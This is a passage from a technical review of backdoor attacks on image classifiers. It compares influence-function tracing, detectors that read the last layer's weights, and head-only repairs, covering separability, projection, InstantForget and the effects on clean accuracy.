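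Suppose there are ten classes, and one feature has a value of 5 on triggered images and 0 on all others. We train on nine poisoned images, one from each class except the target. The network hasn't learned the backdoor yet and assigns almost all probability to each image's true class, so the error is about −1 for the target class and +1 for the true class. With a learning rate of 0.1, each image adds 0.5 to the target row's weight on the trigger feature and subtracts 0.5 from the true class's. Over all nine images, the target row's weight rises by 4.5 while each other row's weight falls by only 0.5, which makes the target row easy to identify.

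If the trigger feature were 0.1 instead of 5, the changes would be 0.09 and −0.01, which could easily be too small to distinguish from the ordinary differences between rows. So the size of the changes in the head depends partly on how strongly the backbone responds to the trigger.

The gradient from poisoned images also shrinks as the network learns the backdoor. Once the network puts these images in the target class with near certainty, their prediction error is close to zero, and so is their gradient. Their earlier effect on the weights remains, but an influence function applied to the finished model uses the small gradient from the end of training. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty, because estimators rank samples that the model predicts confidently as unimportant.

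One experiment used a network trained to tell frogs from airplanes. Its training set contained 10,000 clean images and 150 handwritten zeros labelled as airplanes. Standard influence estimators consistently failed to identify those 150 images as influential when the network classified other zeros. Dividing each gradient by its length removes the estimators' penalty on images with small gradients, and it improved one measure of the ranking by up to 25 times.

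### Why researchers often look only at the last layer

Researchers compute influence functions on the last layer alone mainly because it takes less computation. The Hessian is the same size as the Fisher matrix, so inverting it is manageable for a small head but not for a whole network. According to *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), statisticians first derived influence functions for regression, which resembles a one-layer network. Later researchers extended them to deep networks by treating everything before the last layer as a fixed feature extractor.

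A method called representer points makes the same simplification. Its influence score is proportional to

$$(1 - p_{y_i})\;(h_i \cdot h_{test})$$

where $p_{y_i}$ is the probability that the model gives to training sample $i$'s label. This is quick to compute, but it can't tell us whether the head is more sensitive than the backbone, because it leaves the backbone out.

Using only the last layer can also give better results than using the whole network. In *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026), a last-layer calculation on CIFAR-10 took 30 seconds, while one for the whole network took more than two hours and performed worse. Both calculations tried to predict which training images an outsider could most easily recognise as part of the training set, and neither involved backdoors. The paper suggests that the whole-network calculation did badly because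 influence functions are unreliable in deep networks. Its poor performance doesn't mean that the samples had little effect on the backbone.

The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) reports that Hammoudeh and Lowd found some training-set attacks clearly visible in a network's last layer and others visible only in its first layer, even with the same architecture and dataset. This is the most direct evidence against assuming that the last layer will always reveal the poisoned samples.

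Research on language tasks supports this. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) argues that different examples have similar features by the time they reach the last layer, so their effects on its weights can cancel out. For instance, a clean stop sign and a poisoned one both activate the stop-sign feature, but they have different labels, so they push the same weights in opposite directions. The paper recommends measuring influence at the first layer instead. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) also found that the classification head was poor at identifying mislabeled training samples, but that early and middle attention layers usually did better than the first layer. Those samples had no triggers, so these results may not apply to backdoors.

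### What a fair comparison would require

Comparing the raw gradient norms of different layers would be misleading because layers with more weights tend to have larger norms. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-18 has about 2.36 million weights, and a ten-class head has 5,120. If every weight had a gradient of the same size, the convolutional layer's gradient norm would be about 21 times the head's.

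The size of a layer's gradient also depends on the scale of the features. Doubling all the features and halving the head's weights leaves every prediction unchanged, but it doubles the head's gradient and, in a simple network, halves the gradient of the layer that produces the features. The inverse Hessian corrects for this kind of rescaling, but not for the number of weights.

One remedy would be to divide a poisoned sample's influence on each layer by a typical clean sample's influence on the same layer. No published study seems to have made this kind of comparison for backdoors, with a correction for layer size, so the claim that poisoned samples affect the head more than any other layer is still untested.

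### Tracing a backdoor to its training images

Influence functions can help find the poisoned images even if they don't locate the backdoor within the network. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, start with one test image that the model misclassifies because of the attack, and calculate every training image's influence on that prediction. They then give the test image a random label, alter it (by blurring or rotating it, for example), and calculate the influences again. The influence of poisoned images drops sharply, whereas the influence of clean images shows no clear trend. The researchers repeat this with several alterations, flag the training images whose influence drops nearly every time, and retrain the network without them.

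With BadNets and 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, Δ-Influence found 99.1% of the poisoned images. Only 17.6% of the images it flagged were poisoned, so it also discarded roughly 2,300 clean ones. EK-FAC, the influence function it builds on, found 67.1% of the poisoned images when used alone, and only 2.8% of the images it flagged were poisoned. Across three attacks and two datasets, retraining after Δ-Influence always brought attack success below 5%, while the next-best methods did so in three of the six cases.

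The weakest detection result was for Witches' Brew, an attack that leaves labels unchanged and is designed to make the model misclassify a chosen test image. On CIFAR-10, the method found only 19.4% of the poisoned images, but removing them stopped the attack. When Li and colleagues removed the other 80.6% instead, the attack still succeeded every time. The number of poisoned samples can therefore be a poor predictor of their effect.

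These scores use the network's parameters as a whole. They show which images planted the backdoor, but not which layers it depends on.

### An early signature in the head's weights

Some researchers look for the effect of poisoned samples on the last layer's weights instead of examining the training samples. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh et al., 2021) uses the gradient formula to predict this effect. Most rows gain weight only from images of their own class. The target row also gains weight from poisoned images of every other class, which still have many features of their true classes. In most networks, these features come from a ReLU function and are never negative, so the target row should have an unusually high average weight.

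To test for this, they calculate the average weight $a$ of each row, sort the averages from highest to lowest, and compute

$$Q = \frac{a_{(1)} - a_{(2)}}{a_{(1)} - a_{(C)}}$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. If the highest average is 0.05, the second-highest is 0.02 and the lowest is 0, $Q$ is 0.6. With eight classes, a value above 0.468 means that the top row is an outlier at 90% confidence. The test needs no images.

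Fields and colleagues tested the method on 174 backdoored and 502 clean models from TrojAI, a research programme on detecting backdoors. For triggers made of small coloured polygons, it missed 2% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. The results for Instagram-filter triggers are less certain because the paper's text gives a miss rate of 2% while its table gives 16.3%, both with 9% false alarms. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) repeats the explanation and limits it to triggers that work on any input and networks whose features can't be negative.

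The signature tended to be stronger when the attacker poisoned more of the data, with a correlation of 0.27 for polygons and 0.51 for filters. It also depended on which layers the attacker retrained. In two attacks on a speech-recognition network, the target row's average rose almost twice as much when the attacker retrained only the fully connected layers as when the attacker also retrained some convolutional layers.

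The test failed on a backdoored network that estimates people's ages. The attack had raised the target row's average weight, but that average had started unusually low and still didn't stand out. Fields and colleagues also showed that an attacker can hide the signature by penalising a high average in the target row during training. Attack success fell only from 99.1% to 98.3%, and clean accuracy from 97.6% to 95.8%. However, the penalty left an odd cluster of small negative weights in the target row.

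The average-weight test did much worse in later tests on more networks. In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, it found only 64.08% of backdoored models, with 11.43% false alarms. For a range of patch triggers, it found all 72 backdoored GoogleNet models but none of the 72 PreActResNet18 models. PreActResNet18's features can be negative, so the original argument doesn't apply to it.

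### Two broader detectors from 2026

Two detectors published in May 2026 look for a wider range of changes in the head. Yu and colleagues built HTell, which feeds random feature vectors straight into the head and checks whether it favours one class. For most networks, it works as follows:

1. Generate random vectors of the same length as the features. Use values between 0 and 1 if the network's features are never negative, and values centred on 0 otherwise.
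2. Pass the vectors through the head and average the probability that it gives to each class.
3. Flag the model if the highest average exceeds a threshold, and name that class as the target.

With values between 0 and 1, class $i$'s average score is its constant $b_i$ plus half the sum of the weights in its row. HTell is therefore sensitive to the high average weight that Fields and colleagues looked for, and it can also detect a raised constant.

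The other detector, DFBScanner, comes from mostly the same researchers and reads the head's weights and constants without running the network. It combines up to 62 indicators, including the length of each row and its similarity to the other rows, and compares the resulting profile with the average profile of clean models. The researchers developed it after finding that attacks change the head in different ways. For example, Blended on ResNet-18 mainly raised the target class's constant, not its average weight.

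HTell detected 99.03% of 4,850 backdoored models, with 2.11% false alarms, and took about 13 milliseconds per model. DFBScanner detected 97.22% of 4,320 models, with 4.19% false alarms, and took about one millisecond per model. Neither needs any images, but both need example models to set their thresholds: HTell used 85 clean and 485 backdoored models, and DFBScanner used 160 clean and 864 backdoored models.

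Low poisoning rates made detection somewhat harder. In a test with patch triggers on three sizes of ResNet, HTell detected all 48 backdoored models at 10% poisoning, 46 at 5% and 43 at 1%. Clean-label attacks may not make the head favour a single class, so Yu and colleagues compared those models' responses with a clean average instead. That version detected 86 of 88 backdoored models but wrongly flagged three of 30 clean ones.

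DFBScanner did worst on two networks with several fully connected layers. On CIFAR-10, it detected 80% of backdoored VGG16 models and 66% of backdoored CNN6 models. The researchers think the mark on the last layer is weaker when the attack can spread its changes over several layers. Min and colleagues had a similar problem with Feature Shift Tuning on VGG19-BN.

### Using shifts in the head to guide a repair

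In *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples through Unlearning and Relearning*, Min, Pham and Sun (2024) train the model to *increase* its loss on clean images until its accuracy on them falls below 20%. They then flag the neurons in the head whose weights have changed by an unusually large amount, and restore the original model. Each of these neurons is one row of the head, so flagging a neuron amounts to flagging a class.

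In Min, Pham and Sun's main example, a Blended attack on CIFAR-10 targeted class 0. Class 0 scored 23.20 and class 6 scored 12.43, both above the threshold of 3.5. They take the score for class 6 as a sign that it was involved in the backdoor, but it could also be a false alarm, since class 6 was not the target.

The repair gives the flagged rows random weights and trains *all* the layers on clean images, with a penalty that pushes those rows away from their original directions. In the example, attack success fell to 28.09% within three epochs and 0.49% by the eighth. Across 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet18, attack success averaged about 1.3% after this repair, compared with 11.44% after Feature Shift Tuning.

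The method was less reliable on VGG19-BN, where attacks still succeeded 12.66% of the time on average and SSBA succeeded 36.93% of the time. It also worked poorly against several attacks when it had only 50 or 100 clean images, possibly because it could no longer identify the right neurons. The good results support using the head to choose where to intervene, but they don't show that changing the head alone would be enough, because the repair also changes the backbone.

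### When the mark and the backdoor come apart

An attacker can plant a backdoor without changing the head. HTell and DFBScanner test this by training a clean model, freezing its head, and training only the backbone on poisoned data. This reverses Chen and colleagues' sunglasses attack, which changed only the head. The table gives the percentage of backdoored models that each detector found. The second row shows HTell's results when Yu and colleagues fed the random vectors into the network one block earlier.

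| Detector | Main benchmark | Frozen head, CIFAR-10 | Frozen head, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTell | 99.03 | 10.7 | 5.0 |
| HTell, one block earlier | not reported | 92.1 | 89.3 |
| DFBScanner | 97.22 | 11.7 | 2.5 |

In the HTell experiments, freezing the head raised attack success by about half a percentage point and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. In the DFBScanner experiments, it lowered attack success by 8 to 9 points and clean accuracy by 2 to 3. In both sets of experiments, the backdoor worked even though the head had never been trained on a poisoned image. Detection recovered one block earlier, which suggests that the mark had moved to layers the attacker could still change, although Yu and colleagues do not report the false-alarm rate for that test.

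The head can show signs of a backdoor even when the attacker never trained it. In two further attacks, the attacker supplies a backdoored backbone, and a user trains a new head for it on a different dataset. HTell identified 119 of 120 of the resulting classifiers as backdoored and flagged none of the clean ones. The new heads had two hidden layers. It isn't clear why they favoured the target class, but poisoned samples can't have changed their weights directly. Signs of a backdoor in the head are good evidence that the backdoor has affected the head, but they don't show that it is confined there.

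## Whether the trigger is separable in the features the last layer receives

A head-only repair can work only if the features of triggered images differ from those of clean images of the target class. The backbone stays as the attacker left it, so a new head has to distinguish the two kinds of image using the same features the old head received. Min and colleagues think this separability determines whether tuning the head is enough.

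Separable features don't guarantee success, however. A head that ignores the trigger may exist without training on clean images ever finding it.

### An example with three features

Suppose a classifier has two classes and its backbone produces three features. The head's weights are (2, 0, 3) for the target class and (0, 2, 0) for the other class. A clean image of the target class has features (2, 0, 0) and scores 4 for the target class and 0 for the other. A clean image of the other class has features (0, 2, 0) and scores 0 for the target class and 4 for the other, so the model classifies both images correctly. A trigger changes the second image's features to (0, 2, 3). The image then scores 9 for the target class and 4 for the other, so the model assigns it to the target class.

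The third feature is 0 on all clean images, so ordinary head tuning never changes that feature's weight of 3, as with the yellow-square weight in the toy network. Tuning can defeat the attack only by increasing the other class's lead on its own clean images from 4 to more than 9. The model already labels those images correctly with 98.2% confidence, so the error that drives training is small and keeps shrinking. If half the clean images come from each class, the repair takes about 4,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.5, or about 200,000 at 0.01. If a slightly stronger trigger raised the third feature to 4, the repair would take about 20 times as long.

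Re-initialising the head works much better. Suppose the target class gets a random weight of 0.1 on the third feature. Training on clean images restores the weights on the first two features but doesn't change the 0.1. The triggered image then scores about 0.3 for the target class and 4 for the other class.

Now suppose the backbone maps the triggered image to (2, 0, 0), the same features as a clean image of the target class. Any head gives the two images the same scores, so the defender has to change the backbone.

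Triggered and clean images can also have features that are separable in principle but too close together for most practical repairs. If the triggered image has features (2, 0, 0.1), a head can still separate it from a clean image of the target class, but the third feature, at only 0.1, has to offset the target class's lead of 4. The head's weights on that feature would have to favour the other class by more than 40, and classifying clean images correctly doesn't require such a large difference.

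### How a natural gradient might find the right head

Karim and colleagues removed most backdoors by training the head with the natural gradient, which divides each step by the curvature of the loss on clean images. In the example, the natural gradient can't change the weight of 3 either, because that weight's gradient is exactly 0.

Suppose instead that the third feature is 0.1 on clean images of the other class. The gradient for its weight is 20 times smaller than the gradient for the second feature's weight. The curvature depends on the square of the feature, so it is 400 times smaller. Dividing the gradient by the curvature makes the step for the third weight 20 times larger. Even a small value of the trigger's feature in clean images could therefore be enough for the method to work.

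This depends on which images contain the trace. If clean images of the target class contained it, training would increase the weight of 3 instead. The calculation also treats each weight separately, whereas Karim and colleagues use the full Fisher matrix, which accounts for features that vary together. If every image with a second feature of 2 also had a third feature of 0.1, the method couldn't separate the two features and would barely change the third weight.

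The natural gradient could also defeat the attack without changing the weight of 3. Ordinary gradient steps become tiny as the error on clean images shrinks. In the Fisher matrix that Karim and colleagues use, the curvature shrinks with the square of the error, so dividing the gradient by it keeps the steps large. The other class's lead on its clean images could then pass 9 quickly. The steps would still shrink if the constant added to make the matrix invertible dominated the curvature.

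Both explanations still need testing. A researcher could measure how strongly the head responds to the trigger's shift before and after the repair. A much weaker response afterward would suggest that the method had found the trigger's feature in clean images. If the response stayed the same while the scores on clean images grew, those larger scores would have outweighed the trigger's effect instead.

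### A conflict over ordinary head tuning

The example helps examine why Karim et al. and Min et al. got such different results from ordinary head tuning on CIFAR-10 models with 10% poisoning. Each group tested four attacks, and they had BadNets and Blended in common.

| | Karim and colleagues | Min and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate for the head | 0.01 | 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 |
| Clean images | about 500 | about 1,000 |
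| Network | PreActResNet18 | ResNet-18 |
| Training of the backdoored model | 250 epochs, starting at a rate of 0.01 | 100 epochs, starting at a rate of 0.1 |
| Attack success after head tuning | 93.58% to 98.27% | below 5% |

The learning rate is the most obvious possible cause. In the example, raising it from 0.01 to 0.5 made the repair 50 times faster. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) offers some indirect support. It proposes varying the learning rate between a base value and two maximum values, on the grounds that high rates tend to make a model forget triggers and low rates preserve its usefulness. But this method tunes the whole network, so the results may not apply when only the head is tuned.

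Karim and colleagues' run of 2,500 epochs, if the learning rate stayed at 0.01, is roughly comparable to 50 epochs at 0.5 with the same images and batch size. Attack success fell to 7.13% for Blended, close to what Min and colleagues found, but was still 82.34% for BadNets. The learning rate could therefore explain most of the disagreement about Blended, but it doesn't obviously explain the one about BadNets.

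A difference in trigger strength might account for the rest. A small increase in the trigger's effect can multiply the training time by 20, so a BadNets backdoor that raised the target's score somewhat more than a Blended one could survive the same amount of tuning. The two groups may also have planted BadNets backdoors of different strengths. Momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, could matter too. At 0.9, the value Min and colleagues used for Feature Shift Tuning, it can make steps up to ten times larger.

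The amount of clean data could also contribute. Gradient descent changes each row of the head only by adding multiples of the clean images' feature vectors. With 512 features, 500 images leave at least 12 directions in which the head can't move, while 1,000 images may cover every direction. If part of the trigger's shift lay in an uncovered direction, ordinary tuning would not change the head's response to that part. Twelve of 512 directions is a small share, though, and Karim and colleagues did not vary the number of clean images for ordinary head tuning, so we can't tell how much this mattered.

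The network architecture seems less likely to be responsible, because Min and colleagues found the same pattern with ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, though they did not test PreActResNet18. Differences in how each group trained its backdoored models are harder to rule out. Longer training usually leaves less error on clean images, which would slow later tuning. Zhuang and colleagues also found that a backdoor depended on more layers of ResNet-18 when the attacker used a learning rate of 0.01 rather than 0.1.

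Neither paper can settle this, because each group tested only its own combination of these settings. That would require tuning the head of the same backdoored model at each learning rate with each amount of clean data. Min and colleagues reran the natural gradient method from its published code, but not the ordinary head tuning that Karim and colleagues had compared it with.

Whether the trigger is separable affects how much of the repair can be attributed to the natural gradient. At 10% poisoning, ordinary tuning at a higher learning rate might do almost as well, so the large gap Karim and colleagues reported may partly reflect a weak baseline. Min and colleagues' tests at 1% and 0.5% poisoning are better evidence for the natural gradient, because it removed most backdoors without changing the features, while ordinary head tuning failed even at high learning rates.

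### What plots of the features show

Min and colleagues' main evidence about separability is a set of t-SNE maps of a ResNet-18 with a Blended backdoor, made from half of the CIFAR-10 test images. The triggered images form a group clearly separate from the clean images of the target class at 10% poisoning, but mix with them at 1%.

They also mapped the 1% model after different repairs. Full fine-tuning and retraining the whole network from a random head both left the triggered images mixed with the target class. Training only the backbone under a fixed random head separated the triggered images from that class, and so did Feature Shift Tuning. Of these four repairs, only the two that separated the images removed the backdoor.

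However, the maps can't show that no head would work. A two-dimensional map can't preserve all the distances in a 512-dimensional space, so two groups may mix on the map even if a linear boundary separates them in the original space, particularly if they differ in only a few directions. A more direct test would be to train a linear classifier on the frozen features and measure how well it separates known triggered images from clean images of the target class. A researcher who has the trigger could run this test, but a defender without it could not.

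Separability depends on the network as well as the poisoning rate. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* shows similar maps for several networks and attacks on CIFAR-10. A Blended trigger was separable in ResNet-18 but not in GoogleNet, and BppAttack was separable in PreActResNet18 but not in an EfficientNet. A result for one network may therefore not hold for another, even with the same attack.

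The same paper suggests that how the head adapts depends on how far the trigger shifts the features. If the shift is large, training turns the target row towards it and lengthens the row. If the shift is close to zero, lengthening the row achieves little and can harm clean accuracy, so training makes small adjustments in the direction of the shift or raises the target class's constant. A raised constant should be easier to repair than a weight on the trigger's own feature, because every clean image contributes to the constant's gradient.

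### Attacks that reduce separability

Attackers can make triggered and clean images harder to separate by their features, either by adding triggered images with correct labels to the training set or, if they control training, by penalising differences between triggered and clean features.

Both approaches have drawbacks for the attacker. In Min and colleagues' tests of a patch-trigger attack, the success rate before any repair fell from 96.77% with 150 correctly labelled triggered images to 54.23% with 450. When the attacker controlled training, clean accuracy was about 88% to 90%, whereas most of the study's ordinary backdoored models on CIFAR-10 reached about 94% or more.

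Head-only repairs are also less effective against these attacks, but they don't always fail. Min and colleagues' map of Adaptive-Blend shows the triggered images tightly mixed with the target class. Yet natural-gradient training of the head alone cut the attack's success by about two-thirds, so the features must have been more separable than the map suggests. For attackers who control training, Min and colleagues reported results only for Feature Shift Tuning. Those attackers are the most likely to produce features that no head can separate, so the results omit the hardest test of head-only repair.

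### Removing the trigger's direction from the features

*InstantForget* (Zhenyu Yu, 2026; not the Yu whose group built HTell) studies a defender who can't change any weights and instead edits the features just before they reach the head. The paper first audits projection, a common way to make such edits. Projection finds the directions in which a trigger shifts the features and removes those directions from every image's features.

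Yu gave projection an advantage that real defenders lack, 5,000 pairs of clean and triggered versions of the same image. Subtracting the clean features from the triggered ones gives a matrix of shifts, one row for each pair. A singular value decomposition of this matrix finds the directions that account for most of the shifts. If the columns of $U$ are the top $k$ directions, projection changes the features to

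$$h' = (I - \alpha\,UU^T)\,h$$

where $\alpha$ controls how much of each direction it removes. Yu tried 54 combinations of $k$ and $\alpha$ on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and 10% poisoning, and chose the one with the lowest sum of attack success and lost clean accuracy. The best choice was always to remove a single direction completely. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Attack | Attack success after projection | Cosine similarity of the direction to the target row | Target's average lead after projection |
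|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 13.9% | 0.960 | −0.667 |
| WaNet | 68.3% | 0.967 | 0.108 |
| Blended | 88.8% | 0.961 | 0.444 |
| SIG | 94.1% | 0.928 | 0.754 |

Projection removed most of the BadNets backdoor but left the others largely in place. For every attack, the direction the search found was almost parallel to the target class's row in the head, so the search had not missed the important direction.

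Yu explains the failures by noting that projection changes the prediction if the drop in the target's score and the rise in the best rival's score together exceed the target's lead before projection. This is correct, but the lead minus the drop and the rise is the target's lead after projection. It is therefore no surprise that this difference has a correlation of −0.98 with the share of changed predictions, and the correlation doesn't explain why the target keeps its lead for some triggers and not others.

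The worked example suggests part of the reason. When the trigger only adds a third feature, removing that direction turns (0, 2, 3) back into (0, 2, 0) and repairs the prediction. When the trigger changes (0, 2, 0) to (2, 0, 0), the shift is exactly the difference between the two classes. Removing that direction turns the triggered image and the clean images of both classes into (1, 1, 0), so their scores tie at 2. The high similarities in the table suggest that real triggers push images largely along the direction the head uses to recognise the target class. This doesn't fit well with the argument by HTell's developers that the shift is nearly at right angles to clean features. However, poisoned training also shaped the head's row for the target class, so that row may have turned towards the shift.

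The audit doesn't show that head-only repair must fail. Projecting the features and then applying the head $W$ gives the same result as applying the head $W(I - \alpha UU^T)$ to the original features. Yu therefore tested only 54 heads for each model, and a better one may exist. Min and colleagues found a better one for Blended using ordinary head tuning, with the same dataset, type of network and poisoning rate.

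### Resetting suspicious features

Yu's own method, InstantForget, first decides which images look suspicious and then replaces their features. It works as follows:

1. Compute the mean $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ of the features of 2,000 clean images.
2. For a new image, calculate the squared Mahalanobis distance $(h-\mu)^T\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$. This measures how far the features are from the mean, relative to how much clean features normally vary in that direction.
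3. Flag the image if the distance exceeds a threshold that about 10% of clean images exceed.
4. Replace the features of a flagged image with the average features of clean images outside the target class, and pass the result to the head.

Across four attacks on ResNet-18, the repair lowered attack success from 99.5% to 7.1% and clean accuracy from 95.4% to 89.2%. WaNet was the hardest attack to remove, with 27.7% success after the repair.

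The method behaves more like a detector than a repair. It gives all flagged images identical features and therefore the same label, so a flagged triggered image gets its correct label only by chance. The detector missed 7.4% of triggered images, almost exactly the remaining attack success rate. The defender also has to know the target class to compute the replacement features. Yu used some triggered images to choose the method's settings, though not to fit it to each model.

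The detector gives another measure of separability. With the same settings, the method worked on six of eight networks, but the detector found only 27.2% of triggered images on EfficientNet-B0 and 10.1% on VGG16-BN. The VGG16-BN rate is no better than the detector's false-alarm rate on clean images. Even at 10% poisoning, triggered features don't always stand out from clean ones. But the detector measures distance from the centre of all clean images, not from the target class, so a head might still separate triggered features that the detector misses.

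An attacker who anticipated the method defeated it. Yu trained models with a penalty that kept triggered features close to the centre of the clean ones. The detector still flagged 96.9% of triggered images, but the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time. Flagged images all receive the same replacement features, so the head must have assigned those features to the target class. The attacker had probably trained the head to assign the whole central region to that class.

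#### Destroying the target class

Yu also warns that a defence can lower attack success by making the model unable to recognise the target class. When Yu reset every image, attack success and accuracy on clean images of the target class both fell to 0%. Overall accuracy was 9.8%, which made the failure obvious.

Less extreme damage is easier to miss in the overall accuracy. With class 1 as the target, InstantForget had an overall clean accuracy of 89.1% and classified 93.7% of clean target-class images correctly. With class 3 as the target, overall clean accuracy was 88.5%, but accuracy on the target class was only 72.6%. The damage is even harder to see in datasets with more classes. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, misclassifying every image in one class would lower overall accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

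When triggered and clean target-class features overlap, head-only repair can reject the triggered images only by also rejecting some clean ones. Accuracy on the target class would show whether this had happened, but Karim et al. and Min et al. report accuracy over all classes together.

The reported figures still allow a rough check on the natural-gradient head that removed most of the Blended backdoor at 1% poisoning. The repair lowered overall accuracy by 3.6 points, and the target class makes up a tenth of the test images. Even if that class took the entire loss and no other class improved, its accuracy would have fallen by about 36 points, while attack success fell by 87. Damage to the target class therefore can't explain the whole repair.

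## Whether freezing the earlier layers preserves clean accuracy

A repair that removes the backdoor is of little use if it makes the model much less accurate on ordinary inputs. Karim and colleagues chose to train only the head partly because full fine-tuning often greatly reduced their models' clean accuracy.

Freezing the earlier layers kept clean accuracy high in most experiments, but the backdoor often remained. In some tests with many classes, repairing only the last layer reduced clean accuracy more than repairing the whole network.

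### Reasons for and against

Karim and colleagues attribute the accuracy loss in every fine-tuning method to overfitting on a small clean set, and they expect a larger loss when all the layers can change. Freezing the backbone preserves the features it learned from the much larger training set.

The head can overfit too. If 20 of a defender's 25 photographs of apples happen to have dark backgrounds, the head may learn to associate dark backgrounds with apples. The risk grows with the number of classes, because a head for 100 classes has ten times as many weights as a head for ten, and the same number of clean images leaves a tenth as many for each class.

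Freezing the backbone also does not protect against a clean set with the wrong mixture of classes. Suppose dogs are $r$ times as common, relative to cats, in the clean set as in real use. Training with cross-entropy then tends to raise the dog score by about $\ln r$ relative to the cat score, and it can do this by changing only the head's constants. If $r$ is 2, the shift is 0.69. A cat that scored 3.0 for "cat" and 2.5 for "dog" would now score about 3.2 for "dog", so the model would misclassify it.

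### Accuracy and attack success side by side

The table compares results from five papers, each with its own starting accuracy. Four appeared in earlier sections. The fifth, *PAD-FT* (Xu, Gu and Sakurai, 2024), limits the backbone's activations before tuning the head. All figures are percentages. The rows for Min and colleagues and Karim and colleagues are averages over several attacks.

| Study | Test | Part trained | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success after |
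|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 0.5% and 1% poisoning | Head | 94.68 | 94.35 | 90.91 |
| | | All layers | 94.68 | 92.61 | 74.36 |
| | | All layers, from a random head | 94.68 | 93.64 | 52.60 |
| | | Backbone, under a fixed random head | 94.68 | 91.81 | 15.11 |
| Min and colleagues | CIFAR-100, 0.5% to 5% poisoning | Head, natural gradient | 85.44 | 70.00 | 9.80 |
| | | All layers, from a random head | 85.44 | 80.25 | 0.38 |
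| Karim and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 10% poisoning | Head, natural gradient | 91.64 | 88.31 | 4.32 |
| | | All layers | 91.64 | 85.61 | 6.73 |
| Qin and colleagues | CIFAR-10, federated, BadNets | Head | 78.1 | 76.8 | 90.1 |
| | | Head, from random weights | 78.1 | 80.9 | 39.3 |
| Xu and colleagues | CIFAR-100, Blended, 10% poisoning | Head, after limiting activations | 69.43 | 50.56 | 0.29 |
| *PBP* | Android apps, 0.5% poisoning | Head | 98.53 | 98.57 | 98.69 |
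| | | All layers | 98.53 | 98.63 | 81.53 |
| | | Backbone, under a fixed random head | 98.53 | 98.55 | 70.38 |

Ordinary head tuning lost very little accuracy in most of these tests, but it also left the backdoor working. Both probably happened because the head's weights barely changed. In the first row, a defender who looked only at accuracy would choose head tuning as the best repair, although attack success was slightly higher afterwards than before.

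When head-only repair works, it can preserve more clean accuracy than full fine-tuning. Karim and colleagues found that head-only repair with the natural gradient lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.33 points, compared with 6.03 for ordinary full fine-tuning. Head-only repair also lost less accuracy on GTSRB (2.79 against 6.10), Tiny-ImageNet (4.74 against 7.63) and ImageNet (3.85 against 4.81). The gap widened when the attacker poisoned half the training set. For the Blended attack at that rate, head-only repair lowered accuracy from 83.28% to 76.37%, while full fine-tuning lowered it to 55.70%.

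Karim and colleagues also applied both repairs to a CIFAR-10 model with no backdoor, so leaving a backdoor in place could not make either result look better. Full fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 95.21% to 92.28%, while the head-only repair lowered it only to about 94.1%. Tuning on a small clean set can therefore reduce accuracy even when there is no backdoor to remove.

The head-only repair in these comparisons also used the natural gradient, though, while full fine-tuning did not. When Karim and colleagues applied the natural gradient to every layer, accuracy was higher than with the head-only version for six of seven attacks, and 0.4 points higher on average across all seven. Most of the head-only repair's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning therefore seems to come from the training method, not from freezing the earlier layers. The penalty on changing important weights explains part of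 this advantage, since removing it from the head-only version lowered accuracy by about 0.7 points.

Min and colleagues' tests with at least 10% of the data poisoned support freezing more clearly. Ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoors whether it updated only the head or the whole network, but updating only the head preserved more accuracy. On GTSRB at low poisoning rates, they tuned the head alone using the natural gradient. This removed most of the backdoors' effect, and accuracy barely changed, going from 97.40% to 97.47%.

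In Min and colleagues' CIFAR-100 tests, however, the head-only repair lost more than 15 points of clean accuracy, while training all the layers from a random head lost about five and removed the backdoors more completely. Accuracy after the head-only repair was between 69% and 71% for every attack, which suggests that the tuning itself caused the loss, regardless of the backdoor. Both methods used the same 2,500 clean images, so a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation. The natural-gradient optimiser used in the head-only repair may have suited this network badly. Min and colleagues did not report ordinary head tuning on CIFAR-100, which would have helped to separate the effect of freezing from that of the optimiser.

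Freezing the earlier layers usually preserves clean accuracy, but often because the repair changes very little and leaves the backdoor mostly intact. When repairing only the last layer does remove the backdoor, accuracy tends to fall by a few points, and a good method for tuning the whole network can remove it with no greater loss.

### When accuracy rises after a repair

Simple-Tuning, which retrains the head from random weights, raised accuracy by 2.8 points in the table. This gain depends on how Qin and colleagues measured accuracy. They gave each of 100 clients a different mixture of the ten classes and tested each client's model on data with the same mixture. A client with mostly cats and trucks therefore scores higher with a head that favours those classes, but that head would probably do worse on a balanced test set.

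Ordinary head tuning used the same local images but lowered accuracy to 76.8%. The existing head may already have fitted those images, which were in the original training data, leaving little error to drive adaptation. A random head has to learn everything from the client's images, so it picks up the local mixture. Qin and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it doesn't account for why accuracy fell slightly.

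For models from Ditto, which already gives each client a private model, Simple-Tuning raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 76.5% to 80.8% but lowered the small ConvNet's from 77.9% to 76.7%.

### PAD-FT

Xu and colleagues consider a defender who has the poisoned training set but no separate clean images. Their method, PAD-FT, has three steps.

1. **Select images that are probably clean.** The defender computes a symmetric cross-entropy loss for every training image and keeps the images with the lowest loss in each class. If $p$ is the model's prediction and $y$ is the label, the loss is
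$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell_{CE}(p, y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell_{CE}(y, p)$$
The second term swaps the prediction and the label, which makes the loss less sensitive to wrong labels.
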